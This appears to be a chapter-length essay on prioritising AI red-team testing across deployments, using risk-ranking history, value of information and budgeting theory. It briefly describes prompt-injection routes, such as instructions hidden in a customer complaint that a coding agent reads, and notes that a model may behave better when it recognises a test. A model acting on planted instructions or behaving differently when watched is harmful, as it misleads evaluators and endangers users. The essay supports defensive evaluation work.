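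The US Department of Homeland Security faced an even more mixed set of risks, including terrorism, floods, earthquakes and pandemics, and was working towards analyses that would compare them all. Congress asked for an independent assessment, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) advised the department not to attempt a single assessment across all its activities. It concluded that a common metric for such different risks was "not a practical goal" and was likely to be inaccurate or misleading given the methods of the time.

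Engineers can check their flood models against long records, but a terrorist attack may have no precedent, and the attacker can adapt to the defences. Financial firms can add their risks together because they share a measure called economic capital, the money a firm needs to stay in business through a very bad outcome. The National Research Council committee found nothing equivalent for homeland security. It noted that most companies outside finance use several measures side by side, such as economic loss and recovery time.

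AI companies also face both well-recorded accidents and attacks without precedent. A retailer can count its mistaken refunds. But suppose experts put a deployment's yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people between one in a million and one in ten thousand. Expected deaths then range from 0.01 to 1 a year. A medical tool that causes an expected 0.1 deaths a year could rank above or below that deployment, even though both harms are measured in deaths.

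The committee also saw that a single number can hide poor information. In one of the department's tools, experts rated each site from 1 to 5 on features that might attract terrorists, and the tool then multiplied and added the ratings. Its developers presented the results to three or four significant figures. In the formula for some grants, officials gave every applicant the same vulnerability score, partly because they lacked the staff to assess each one. The result depended mostly on population.

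The people who act on a score may need the information behind it. Staff at the federal health department, who prepare medicines and equipment for biological and chemical attacks, declined to rely on Homeland Security's risk assessments. They wanted to group all the attacks that would leave victims needing help to breathe, since the same preparations would serve for each, but they couldn't because they had received only a finished document, without the data or software. The National Research Council committee recommended that analysts who combine several kinds of harm into a weighted sum always keep and report the separate figures too.

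It presented comparisons between ways to reduce risk as more promising. A larger public health workforce helps with both a biological attack and a flu pandemic, so one model can include both benefits. Similarly, a test of what a coding agent is allowed to access could reveal routes to both data theft and broken software. Comparing options this way avoids the need for a common unit only when one option is at least as good as the others for every harm. If one test would mainly protect privacy and another would mainly prevent financial loss, the company still has to decide how to weigh privacy against financial loss.

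### What happened when the EPA ranked its problems

Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to compare very different harms in *Unfinished Business* (1987) without putting them all on one scale. It consisted of an overview and four technical reports, including separate ones from the cancer, non-cancer and ecological work groups.

The comparison was still useful. According to GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the officials rated contamination from hazardous waste sites as a relatively low risk, although it received extensive public attention and federal money. They rated indoor air pollution and pesticides as greater risks, but these received far less of both. The risk from waste sites may have been low because the agency was already controlling it, so the ratings didn't prove that the money was wasted. The agency also had little freedom to move money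 or set priorities across all its work, because its powers came from about a dozen environmental laws with different aims and standards.

EPA's Science Advisory Board followed up with *Reducing Risk* (1990). William Reilly, who ran the agency, used its release to start a national debate on whether comparative risk should guide environmental priorities. EPA Journal (1991) asked its readers whether the science was adequate for that. *Ranking Risk Inequities* (Graham and Richardson, 1995) reports that Reilly later told Congress the share of the agency's resources going to "high-risk" problems had risen from about 15% to 30% during his time there. This is some evidence that ranking can change where money goes, but it doesn't show that the new spending prevented more harm than the old.

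The public worried most about problems such as hazardous waste sites, while environmental scientists worried more about global warming and damage to the ozone layer. Some of this disagreement may have been about facts, but people who agree on the number of deaths can still rank risks differently. Graham and Richardson demonstrated this with 1991 death rates for black and white Americans. They ranked causes of death by how unequal the two groups' rates were, first by ratio and then by difference.

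| Cause of death, men | Black death rate per 100,000 | White death rate per 100,000 | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 0.2 | 0.0 | 10.00 | 0.2 |
| Cancer | 242.4 | 159.5 | 1.52 | 82.9 |

Syphilis was the most unequal cause of death by ratio (the white rate is above zero before rounding), and cancer was the most unequal by difference. Across 31 causes of death among men, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would mean the same order. The data were good and every cause was measured in deaths, so the rankings disagreed only because they used two different, reasonable definitions of inequality. A company that wants its ranking to reflect fairness between groups of users will also have to choose between ratios and differences.

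### The argument that a budget already makes the comparison

Defenders of comparative risk had a strong reply to these objections, which was that an agency with limited staff and money has to decide which problems to work on and how much effort each should get. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the EPA's policy analysis office, made this argument. The New York Law Journal's *Comparative Risk Assessment in New York* (1996) gives it as one of the two main reasons for comparing risks, and notes that analysts often convert different problems into statistical lives saved. An organisation that refuses to compare two harms still compares them implicitly when it divides its budget between them, and nobody can examine that comparison.

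Implicit comparisons can also contradict each other. Suppose a company twice has to choose between two tests that require equal effort. In the first choice, it funds a test that will prevent $50,000 in mistaken refunds over one that will prevent 20 disclosures of private records, as if a disclosure is worth less than $2,500. In the second, it funds a test that will prevent 10 disclosures over one that will prevent $60,000 in mistaken refunds, as if a disclosure is worth more than $6,000. Reversing both choices would have prevented 10 more disclosures and $10,000 more in mistaken refunds, so no view about the value of privacy could justify the choices the company made.

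So the defenders are right that a company with one budget can't avoid trading one harm against another. But that doesn't mean it should make the trade inside a risk score, where a manager who sees only the total can't find the value judgement behind it. *Worst Things First?*, a 1995 collection on the EPA debate edited by Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding, describes the controversy that followed when officials made implicit priorities explicit. Such controversy is a real drawback, but a company that avoids it risks making choices like the two above.

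### Working out which comparisons to report

Before ranking two deployments, a company should check that their testers used the same definition of success, the same kind of attacker and the same way of counting attempts. If they didn't, it should recalculate the success rates from the records of individual attempts or run the tests again. It should then have people check the judge's decisions on a sample from each deployment.

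The difference must also be larger than chance would easily produce. If testers try 100 requests once each against two systems and succeed twice against one and five times against the other, the gap of three percentage points has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is too large to support a ranking. With 1,000 requests and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points and the ranking is fairly reliable. If chance could easily explain a gap, the company should report a tie.

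When deployments cause different kinds of harm, a company can often report a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. One deployment ranks above another if it is at least as harmful in every respect and more harmful in at least one. The table splits the expected harm of the four deployments by kind, using invented figures that match the earlier totals.

| Deployment | Financial loss a year | Private records exposed a year | Patients seriously injured a year | Combined harm |
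|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: public chat assistant | $400,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 100 |
| B: coding agent with production access | $700,000 | 500 | 0 | 80 |
| C: medical summariser | $50,000 | 750 | 3 | 50 |
| D: internal search | $30,000 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

The combined figures count one unit of harm for every $10,000 lost, one for every 50 records exposed and ten for every serious injury to a patient. D ranks last whatever the weights, because no other deployment has a lower figure than D for any kind of harm. That settles three of the six pairs, but the order of A, B and C depends on the weights. A serious injury currently counts the same as a loss of $100,000. If it counted the same as a loss of $300,000, C's total would rise from 50 to 110 and C would move from third place to first.

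Uncertainty can leave some of the ranked pairs unranked. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, D might lose more money than C, and the partial order would no longer rank them. Most people would probably still put C higher because of the injured patients, but that depends on how much weight they give injuries relative to money. The National Research Council committee noted that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten is not unusual even in mature risk assessments, so a strict partial order may leave most pairs unranked. A company can rank more pairs by agreeing on a range of acceptable weights and reporting the pairs whose order stays the same across that range.

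Separate lists are better when deployments don't share enough measurements to compare them in this way. A company might have a good record of financial losses for its refund agent but only expert opinion about whether its most capable model could help someone make a weapon. It can rank the refund agent against other agents that move money, and the model against others that might help an attacker, without claiming to know how risks on one list compare with risks on the other. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) prefers open expert judgement to category scores that look objective for threats that analysts have little time or data to assess. The same approach would suit harms that a company can't defensibly quantify.

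A company can act on some findings without measuring a rate. If a red-teamer shows that an attack can make the coding agent delete the customer database, the company should fix the flaw no matter how often the attack works or where the agent ranks.

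## Turning a ranking into an allocation of effort

The next tester should go where the marginal value (the harm that another block of testing would remove) is highest. A risk ranking orders deployments by expected harm instead, so a company that starts at the top and works down may assign testers where they remove little harm. A dangerous deployment may already have had so many testers that another would find little, or it may have faults that nobody knows how to fix.

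In *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, MacKenzie (2015) gives advice on building risk scores, but recommends basing careful decisions on a fuller description of the risk instead. Citing Cox, the critic of risk matrices, MacKenzie argues that a choice between ways of reducing risk should depend on their cost and effectiveness.

### Two ways to spend six blocks

If the company with four deployments assigns its six blocks from the top of the list down, the public chat assistant (A) gets its maximum of four and the coding agent (B) gets the other two. The blocks on A remove 12 + 8 + 5 + 3 = 28 units of expected harm and those on B remove 30 + 20 = 50, for a total of 78.

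The company could instead fund the six blocks with the highest marginal values, whichever deployments they are on. These are worth 30, 20, 18, 12, 12 and 10 units. Three are on B, two on the medical summariser (C) and one on A. Together they remove 102 units, 31% more than before, with the same testers working the same number of days.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
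| Fill from the top of the ranking | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Divide in proportion to expected harm | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 93 |
| Fund the highest marginal values | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 102 |

Dividing the blocks in proportion to expected harm recovers more than half the difference. Much of the loss from working down the list therefore comes from finishing one deployment before starting the next.

Choosing one block at a time gives the best total here because the blocks take equal time, their values never rise along a row, and work on one deployment doesn't affect another. If the blocks take different amounts of time, the company should compare the harm removed per day of work. If values rise along a row, it needs to look more than one block ahead. Suppose a fifth deployment needed one block just to build a realistic test environment, and a second block would then remove 50 units. A company that looked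 only one block ahead would never start on that deployment. It should treat the two blocks as a package worth 25 units a block, which beats the blocks worth 12 and 10.

The marginal values don't have to be very accurate. The company would fund B's first block whether it removed 20 units or 60. Errors matter near the cut-off value, the lowest marginal value that the company still funds, here 10. If A's second block removed 11 units instead of 8, it should replace C's second block. So the company should spend its time on the doubtful estimates close to 10 and leave the rest rough. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a company's choice of language model for each kind of work. Better measurement is worth paying for only if it changes a choice with enough money at stake. In one of the paper's calculations, the missing information was worth about $35,000, and better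 information offered more than a cleverer optimisation method applied to the same estimates.

The internal search tool (D) gets no testing under any of the three methods. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that D is safe. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a way to reallocate test runs as results arrive, includes the same caution about scenarios that receive few runs. The company should record D as unexamined.

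### What makes a test worth running

A rough formula for the marginal value of a test is

chance of finding a new fault × chance that the company fixes it × harm the fix removes.

A's first block might have a 40% chance of finding something new, a 75% chance that the company then fixes it, and 40 units of harm at stake. Multiplying these gives 12. B's figures might be 75%, 80% and 50 units, which gives 30. A has more expected harm in total, but testers have already examined it at length, so they are less likely to find anything new. If they have already reported a fault, the company needs an engineer to fix it and gains little from finding it again.

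A test that doesn't lead to a repair can still be useful if it changes a decision about whether or how to release a system. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting from that decision. The evaluator first identifies who will use the result and for what, then works out the threats, the capabilities an attacker would need from the model, and the level at which each capability becomes dangerous. In the paper's example, a decision-maker must decide whether to allow deployment of a system that might help programmers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. Even an excellent test of how well the system helps trained security experts could be of little use for that decision.

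Decision theorists call the benefit of making a better-informed decision the value of information. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a new agent change records in a live database. Access would bring the company 30 units of benefit. If the agent has a hidden flaw, access would also cause 100 units of damage. Without access there is neither benefit nor damage. The table shows what a perfect test for the flaw would be worth.

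| Chance of a flaw | Expected harm with access | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Grant access | 0.7 |
| 10% | 10 | Grant access | 7 |
| 30% | 30 | Either | 21 |
| 60% | 60 | Withhold access | 12 |
| 90% | 90 | Withhold access | 3 |

In the second row, a company without a test grants access and expects a net gain of 30 − 10 = 20. With the test, it grants access only to a sound agent and expects 90% × 30 = 27, so the test is worth 7. The test is worth most in the middle row, where the company can't tell which choice is better. An agent with a 90% chance of a flaw would rank first for expected harm, but the company would withhold access even without the test. The test is worth 3 units there because it lets the company accept the occasional sound agent it would otherwise have turned down, not because it reduces harm.

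These values assume that the company will act on the result. If the launch date is fixed and no manager would withhold access whatever the testers found, the test is worth nothing in any row. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which a planner chooses between two options without knowing which of two situations applies. The better option is worth 8.8 points on average. If the planner could learn which situation applies before choosing, the average would rise to 10.8, but only because the planner would switch options in one situation.

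The value also depends on which test the company runs. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) compares three ways to measure whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the specific code that contains planted flaws. It takes little effort to run, and a model that clearly fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed against a real target. A success is much less informative, because real attackers don't get such hints. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in but requires more setup. CyberGym covers more flaws and is more realistic, but appears to be the most expensive of the three.

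Mougan and colleagues would rule out any test if another is at least as informative and less of a burden, counting staff time, compute and interference with the developer's business. None of the three tests is ruled out this way, so choosing among them takes judgement. They add that evaluators learn little from a test if models already get nearly full marks on it, or if it is so hard that progress doesn't show. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which has to decide how much testing it can lawfully demand from developers, although they write in a personal capacity. They have no agreed way to measure how informative a test is, so their framework can help a company discard poor tests but can't produce the marginal values in the portfolio table. A company that builds such a table should still give each kind of test its own row, because "another block on B" could refer to very different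 tests.

### When risk reductions are correlated

So far, each block has removed the same amount of harm whatever else the company funded. In *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) considers measures whose benefits are uncertain and correlated. One common piece of advice is to score each measure, then fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox shows that when benefits are correlated, this fails to achieve the greatest benefit and conflicts with another common piece of advice, which is to choose the set of measures that does the most good as a whole.

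Suppose, for example, that a company can run only two of three tests. It believes next year's attackers will rely either on instructions hidden in web pages or on stolen passwords, and it considers the two equally likely. Tests X and Y check two different deployments for weaknesses to hidden instructions, while test Z checks for weaknesses to stolen passwords.

| Test | Harm removed if attackers hide instructions | Harm removed if attackers steal passwords | Average |
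|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | 38 | 0 | 19 |
| Z | 0 | 36 | 18 |

A list ordered by average benefit selects X and Y. Together they remove 78 units of harm or none, for an average of 39. X and Z remove 40 or 36, for an average of 38. Suppose the year's harm without tests would be 100 units in either case, and anything above 70 would put the company out of business. With X and Y, the company has a 50% chance of closing. With X and Z, 60 or 64 units of harm remain, so the company survives either way.

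Better scores wouldn't solve this. On its own, Z is worse than Y, because it is equally likely to be useful but removes less harm when it is. Z is the better choice only alongside X, and no score that rates each test separately can reflect that.

However, the example depends on the company wanting to avoid a very bad year. If it cared only about the average, X and Y would be the right choice, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however strongly the parts are correlated. The argument is therefore weaker for harms like mistaken refunds, which a large retailer can absorb in a bad year, than for harms that could destroy a company or kill many people.

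Choosing tests from the top of a ranked list can also remove less harm on average than another choice would, if two of the tests look for the same fault. Suppose the chat assistant and the coding agent share a model with a flaw, and fixing the flaw would remove 50 units of harm. A test of the assistant has a 60% chance of finding the flaw. A test of the agent has a 50% chance, but finds it only when the first test would too. Alone, these tests would remove an average of 30 and 25 units. A third test, of the medical summariser, looks for something else and would remove an average of 20. Running the top two tests removes 30 units on average, because the second adds nothing to the first, while running the first and third removes 50.

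Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which means comparing whole sets of measures, as an investor compares combinations of shares. This is easy for a small company, because there are only 68 ways to divide six blocks among four deployments with at most four blocks each, and a spreadsheet can check them all. Estimating how the benefits are related is the hard part, since 200 deployments make 19,900 pairs. A practical shortcut is to group deployments that share a model or are open to the same method of attack, then check that most of the effort doesn't go to a single group.

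### When a list is good enough

A simple ranked list works well if it ranks measures by risk reduction per unit of cost. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated choices among risk-reducing measures with different costs. Choosing by common risk formulas, such as probability multiplied by impact, removed as little as 60% of the risk that the best possible choices would have removed. Choosing by risk reduction per unit of cost removed 98–100% of that amount at every budget except the smallest.

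The smallest budgets are a problem, probably because a measure can't be partly carried out. Suppose a company has ten days. One test takes six days and removes 12 units of harm, and another takes ten days and removes 18. The first removes more per day, but choosing it leaves four days, which may be too few for anything else. With a budget of 500 days, four spare days would hardly matter.

Cox simulated independent benefits, so the good result doesn't apply when benefits are correlated. But the result shows that most companies should first change what their ranking measures, and use more elaborate methods only if many of their deployments share the same weaknesses.

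Even a list based on expected harm may be adequate if the company has the budget for most of the testing it wants. These are the totals for the four-deployment portfolio at different budgets.

| Blocks available | Harm removed, filling from the top | Harm removed, highest marginal values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 80 |
| 6 | 78 | 102 |
| 8 | 97 | 117 |
| 10 | 125 | 128 |
| 12 | 134 | 134 |

With twelve blocks, both methods give A, B and C everything they can use. With four, working down the ranking gives all four to the chat assistant and removes about a third of the expected harm that they could remove. Organisations with the fewest testers therefore lose the most by working down a list ranked by expected harm, although they may also have the least time to estimate anything else.

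Expected harm is also a fair guide when a company has just launched several similar deployments and tested none of them. The chances of finding and fixing a fault are then roughly the same for each, so the marginal value of testing depends mainly on how much harm there is to remove.

### How much a clean result can show

Some deployments stay near the top of a ranking because they might cause a severe harm that testers have never seen. Running the same benchmark for longer may do little to settle the question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how far a series of harmless test runs should change someone's mind:

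Λ = [(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of independent runs, *q*₁ is the chance that a single run produces the harm if the system is unsafe, and *q*₀ is the same chance if the system is acceptably safe. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of *n* clean runs if the system is unsafe, divided by their probability if it is acceptably safe. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is 1, the clean runs do not change the odds.

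Suppose an unsafe system causes a certain harm once in 10,000 runs and a safe one never does. After 1,000 clean runs, Λ is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, so the clean runs are only about 1.1 times more likely if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. Someone who was 50% confident that the system was unsafe should now be 47.5% confident. That would fall to 27% after 10,000 clean runs and below 5% after about 30,000.

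Kaur usually makes a harder comparison, between a given rate of harm and half that rate, because developers often claim to have halved a problem. For a harm that occurs once in 100 runs, 458 clean runs shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the same shift takes 46,049 clean runs. So ordinary benchmarks can give useful reassurance about common harms, and Kaur objects to critics who dismiss them altogether.

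The formula also sets a limit on what any benchmark of a given size can show. If evaluators can afford at most *N* runs, a clean result can reach the Λ they need only when the harm rate is above roughly

−ln *τ* ÷ [*N* × (1 − *r*)],

where *τ* is the Λ they need and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. With 100,000 runs, *r* at one half and a modest aim of halving the odds (*τ* = 0.5), the limit is about one harm in 72,000 runs. If the harm is rarer than that, even a perfectly clean benchmark won't halve the odds.

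Severe harms call for a smaller *τ*. Kaur describes a regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs those odds to fall a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean runs for a harm that occurs once in 100 runs and 92,097 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Test-writers often produce many versions of the same request. If 520 requests come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they provide only about as much information as 153 independent requests. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in live use. Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them and doesn't claim that any particular danger falls below the limit. The mathematics is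 standard and was in use in medical statistics by 1983.

### Finding rare harms another way

Clean test runs don't make a system safer, and further runs may have only a tiny chance of exposing a rare flaw. Suppose an agent carries out ten million tasks a year and has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that wipes a customer's data about once in a million tasks, doing 22 units of damage each time. Its expected harm is 0.5 × 10 × 22 = 110 units, which would put it above the chat assistant at the top of the ranking. But if the flaw exists, 1,000 test runs have only about a 0.1% chance of triggering it. Even if engineers fixed the flaw as soon as it was found, those runs would remove only 0.11 units of expected harm. Running 100,000 tests would remove about 10 units, no more than a second block on the medical summariser would remove.

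Someone could instead review the agent's permissions for any route by which it could delete customer data. If the flaw exists and this review has a 50% chance of finding and closing the route, it removes 55 units. The agent may therefore belong at the top of the list for a permissions review and near the bottom for more benchmark runs.

A red-team campaign can also provide far more evidence than a benchmark with the same number of prompts. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws out the harm in 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If a campaign using it finds nothing, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable system as for an unsafe one. Getting the same evidence from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts, even for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs. But if the procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, finding nothing is only 1.5 times as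 likely for an acceptable system. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a procedure can distinguish acceptable systems from unsafe ones.

To learn the 90% figure, testers have to try the procedure on systems they already know to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such systems but almost never publish how often their red-teamers succeed against them. Testers also have to count a whole campaign as one run, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

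If testers have the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), they can estimate how often a rare harm would occur without waiting for it to happen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method in which testers alter a copy of the model to make it unsafe, then use the copy's answers to work out how often the original would give harmful ones. For example, the altered copy might give a harmful answer in 100 of 1,000 runs. If the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, it would give a harmful answer in about one in 10,000 runs. Developers and companies that run open models can use this method, but a company that rents a model through a supplier's interface can't, because it doesn't have the weights.

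## Letting each team set its own priorities

If 200 deployments can each use four blocks of testing, a central office would need 800 estimates, one for the marginal value of each block, to fund the most valuable ones. The teams that run the deployments already know most of the facts behind those estimates, so if they choose their own tests, nobody has to collect those facts centrally.

Companies face the same problem when they allocate capital. Almazan, Chen and Titman (2018) describe budgeting inside firms as partly "bottom-up", with better-informed units asking headquarters for capital, and partly "top-down", with headquarters allocating it at its own discretion. A company can similarly give its teams a say over testing by giving each team a fixed budget, announcing a minimum value that every test must meet, or having all teams apply the same decision procedure to their own information.

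### Fixed budgets

Suppose the company with four deployments has two departments. Information runs the public chat assistant (A) and internal search (D), while Operations runs the coding agent (B) and the medical summariser (C). Each department gets three of the six blocks and uses them where it expects to remove the most harm. Information uses all three on A and removes 12 + 8 + 5 = 25 units. Operations uses two on B and one on C and removes 30 + 20 + 18 = 68. Together they remove 93 units. Filling from the top of the risk ranking removes 78, and the best possible allocation removes 102.

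The whole loss comes from the split, since neither department made a mistake. Information used its last block to remove 5 units, while Operations had no block left for a test that would have removed 12.

| Blocks for Information (A, D) | Blocks for Operations (B, C) | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 97 |
| 1 | 5 | 102 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 93 |
| 4 | 2 | 78 |

The even split was also reasonable. The two departments' deployments have 105 and 130 units of expected harm, so dividing six blocks in proportion gives 2.7 and 3.3, which round to three each. To do better, headquarters needs to know how much Information would lose with one block fewer and how much Operations would gain with one more. If the answers are 5 and 12, moving a block to Operations raises the total to 100. If the next answers are 8 and 10, moving another block raises it to 102. If the answers are then 12 and 7,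 headquarters stops, because another move would lower the total.

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, calls this kind of reallocation "winner-picking". He argues that headquarters can create value by shifting funds between projects even when it can't raise more money overall. A safety team with a fixed headcount is in roughly the same position. His model also implies that headquarters may sometimes choose between projects better when it oversees a small, focused set of them. That seems plausible for testing too, since a manager who oversees only coding agents can judge two requests more easily than one who has to compare a coding agent with a medical tool.

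Evidence from real firms is less encouraging. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) describe wide agreement that firms with several unrelated businesses are worth less than those businesses would be separately (the "diversification discount"), but much less agreement about why. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* discusses one explanation, that headquarters spends too much on some divisions and too little on others. An office that moves testers between departments could make the same mistake, in which case a fixed split would have been safer.

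Fixed budgets also give departments no reason to exaggerate, because their reports don't affect their share, and they save the work of checking those reports. In Harris and Raviv's *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998), senior managers delegate more when proposals take more work to investigate. By that logic, companies should delegate a lot of AI testing, since judging whether a test is worthwhile can take nearly as much skill as running it. But the model assumes that junior managers want similar things to senior ones, which may not be true of a team whose bonus depends on a launch date.

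### A common cut-off value

The office can announce the smallest reduction in harm for which it will fund a block, instead of fixing each department's budget. Each deployment's team then asks for every block that meets this cut-off. The office doesn't know in advance which cut-off will fit its budget, so it tries one and adjusts.

| Cut-off | A | B | C | D | Blocks requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
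| 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

At a cut-off of 9, the teams' requests match the budget, and the requested blocks remove 102 units, the best possible total, without anyone compiling a central list. Any cut-off above 8 and up to 10 would give the same result. The office has learned only how many blocks each team wants at three cut-offs.

This method comes from Everett (1963), *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Suppose the office has each team take the units it removes and subtract 9 for every block it uses, and each team picks the number of blocks that leaves the most. Together the teams use six blocks and remove 102 units, which leaves 48 after subtracting 6 × 9 = 54. If another way of using six blocks removed more than 102 units, it would leave more than 48 after the same subtraction,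 so at least one team would have more left than under its own choice. That is impossible because each team has already made its best choice, so no better allocation of the six blocks exists.

Even if the benefits of testing rise and fall irregularly, any allocation the method finds is the best one for the effort it uses, but there may be no cut-off that fits the budget. Suppose two teams each propose a test that takes four blocks and removes 48 units if completed, but nothing if stopped early. Above a cut-off of 12, neither team asks for anything. Below it, they ask for eight blocks in total, and the company has six. *Letters to the Editor* (*Operations Research*, 1965) raised this kind of objection to Everett's method, that each separate problem is easy to solve but there may be no visible way to combine the answers into even a roughly good plan. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier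 Solution* adds that, for all-or-nothing projects, the method can find some of the best allocations but not others.

With diminishing returns, the worst that can happen is a tie. If the company had four blocks, for example, A's first and B's third would both be worth 12 but only one would fit, and the office could pick either. Large all-or-nothing tests need a separate decision because no cut-off will settle them.

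The teams also need the same unit of harm. At the exchange rates already used for the portfolio, a cut-off of 9 means a block must prevent $90,000 in losses, the exposure of 450 records, 0.9 of a serious injury, or an equivalent mixture of these. The office has to publish those rates with the cut-off, or each team will use its own.

The company can also see whether it has enough testers. A seventh block would remove 8 units, the equivalent of $80,000. If ten evaluator-days cost $15,000, the company should find more testers before it spends much time refining its allocation.

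### Exaggerated estimates

So far every team has reported honestly. Suppose A's team instead triples its estimates, to 36, 24, 15 and 9. At a cut-off of 9 the teams now ask for nine blocks, so the office raises the cut-off above 12 to make the requests fit. A gets three blocks, B gets two and C gets one. By the reported figures these blocks remove 143 units, but they actually remove 93, because A's two extra blocks remove only 13 units, while the blocks that B and C each lose would have removed 22 in total. A central office that pooled the same estimates in one list would make the same mistake.

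If every team tripled its figures, the blocks would stay in the same order and the cut-off would triple. Exaggeration distorts the allocation only when it differs between teams. But even uniform exaggeration prevents the company from comparing the cut-off with the cost of hiring.

Unlike money, testing isn't always something teams want. A team that hopes to launch next week may understate its risks. If B's team divided its estimates by three, B would get two blocks instead of three, A would get the extra one, and the total would fall to 98. In this example, understating risk does less damage than exaggerating it, but it leaves the coding agent with 30 units of expected harm instead of 18.

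Harris and Raviv (1996) argue in *The Capital Budgeting Process* that firms' budgeting rules are a response to problems like these, where the people with the information also have their own interests. In their model, firms invest too little where capital is most productive and too much where it is least productive. The even split between departments follows the same pattern, since Operations had the more productive tests but got too little, while Information funded a test worth 5. So a company may have to accept a somewhat blunt allocation if it can't trust its teams' numbers.

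The office can reduce the loss by combining a guaranteed allowance with checks on requests for more. Suppose each department gets two blocks without having to justify them, which removes 20 + 50 = 70 units. The departments then compete for the other two. Operations asks for tests worth 18 and 12, and Information asks for one that it claims is worth 15 but is really worth 5. If the office believes both departments, it chooses the tests worth 18 and 5, and the total is again 93. If a reviewer looks closely at the claims of 15 and 12, the reviewer rejects the false one, Operations gets both blocks, and the total is 100. The allowance makes this 2 units less than the best allocation, but the office has to check only a few doubtful requests.

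The office can also check a team's claims against past results. Say A's team claimed that a block had a 90% chance of removing 40 units, when the true chance was 30%. One block that removes nothing could be bad luck. Three in a row would happen only 0.1% of the time if the claim were true, but 34% of the time at the real rate (assuming the results are independent), so the office could then reasonably discount the team's next request. This works less well for very severe, very rare harms, because a team could exaggerate those for years before anything happened to contradict it.

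### Tests that help several teams

An honest team can still pass over a valuable test if most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose A, B and C run on the same base model, and one block spent testing that model would remove 7 units from A, 8 from B and 6 from C. At a cut-off of 9, none of the three teams will fund it. Yet it removes 21 units in total, more than any other block except B's first. If the company funded it instead of C's second block, which is worth 10, the total would rise from 102 to 113. (This assumes that the test finds faults the other blocks would miss.)

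The teams could share the effort. If A's team contributed 3.3 of the ten days, B's 3.8 and C's 2.9, each would get a better return than from any other test it might add. But A's team has a reason to refuse. B and C together would gain 14 units from a full block, so their teams might run it anyway, and A would benefit without contributing. If C's team refuses for the same reason, B's team would gain only 8 units by running the test alone, so nobody runs it.

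Departments do better than separate teams in this example because Operations runs both B and C, so it would count the 14 units and fund the block. More generally, the people who decide on a test should be responsible for most of the deployments it affects. Where that isn't possible, the company can give the base model its own row in the portfolio, with a first block worth 21, and put someone in charge of it.

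Shared tools raise the same difficulty. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is a first-hand account of Microsoft's central AI red team. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. That volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates part of the work. A product group with only one chatbot to test would have had much less reason to build it.

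Microsoft's arrangement is partly central and partly local. The red team starts from the harm a particular product could do, given the system's capabilities and where people use it. For example, it doesn't try attacks written in advanced encodings on a small model that couldn't decode them. The red team looks for risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

Some faults lie in how deployments interact, not in any single deployment. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) points out that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination. Suppose the chat assistant copies customers' complaints into tickets that the coding agent reads. An attacker could hide instructions to the agent in a complaint. The assistant's team might see an accurately copied complaint, and the agent's team might assume that internal tickets are trustworthy, so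 neither team would have a reason to put the route between the two systems on its list.

### One evaluator, four developers

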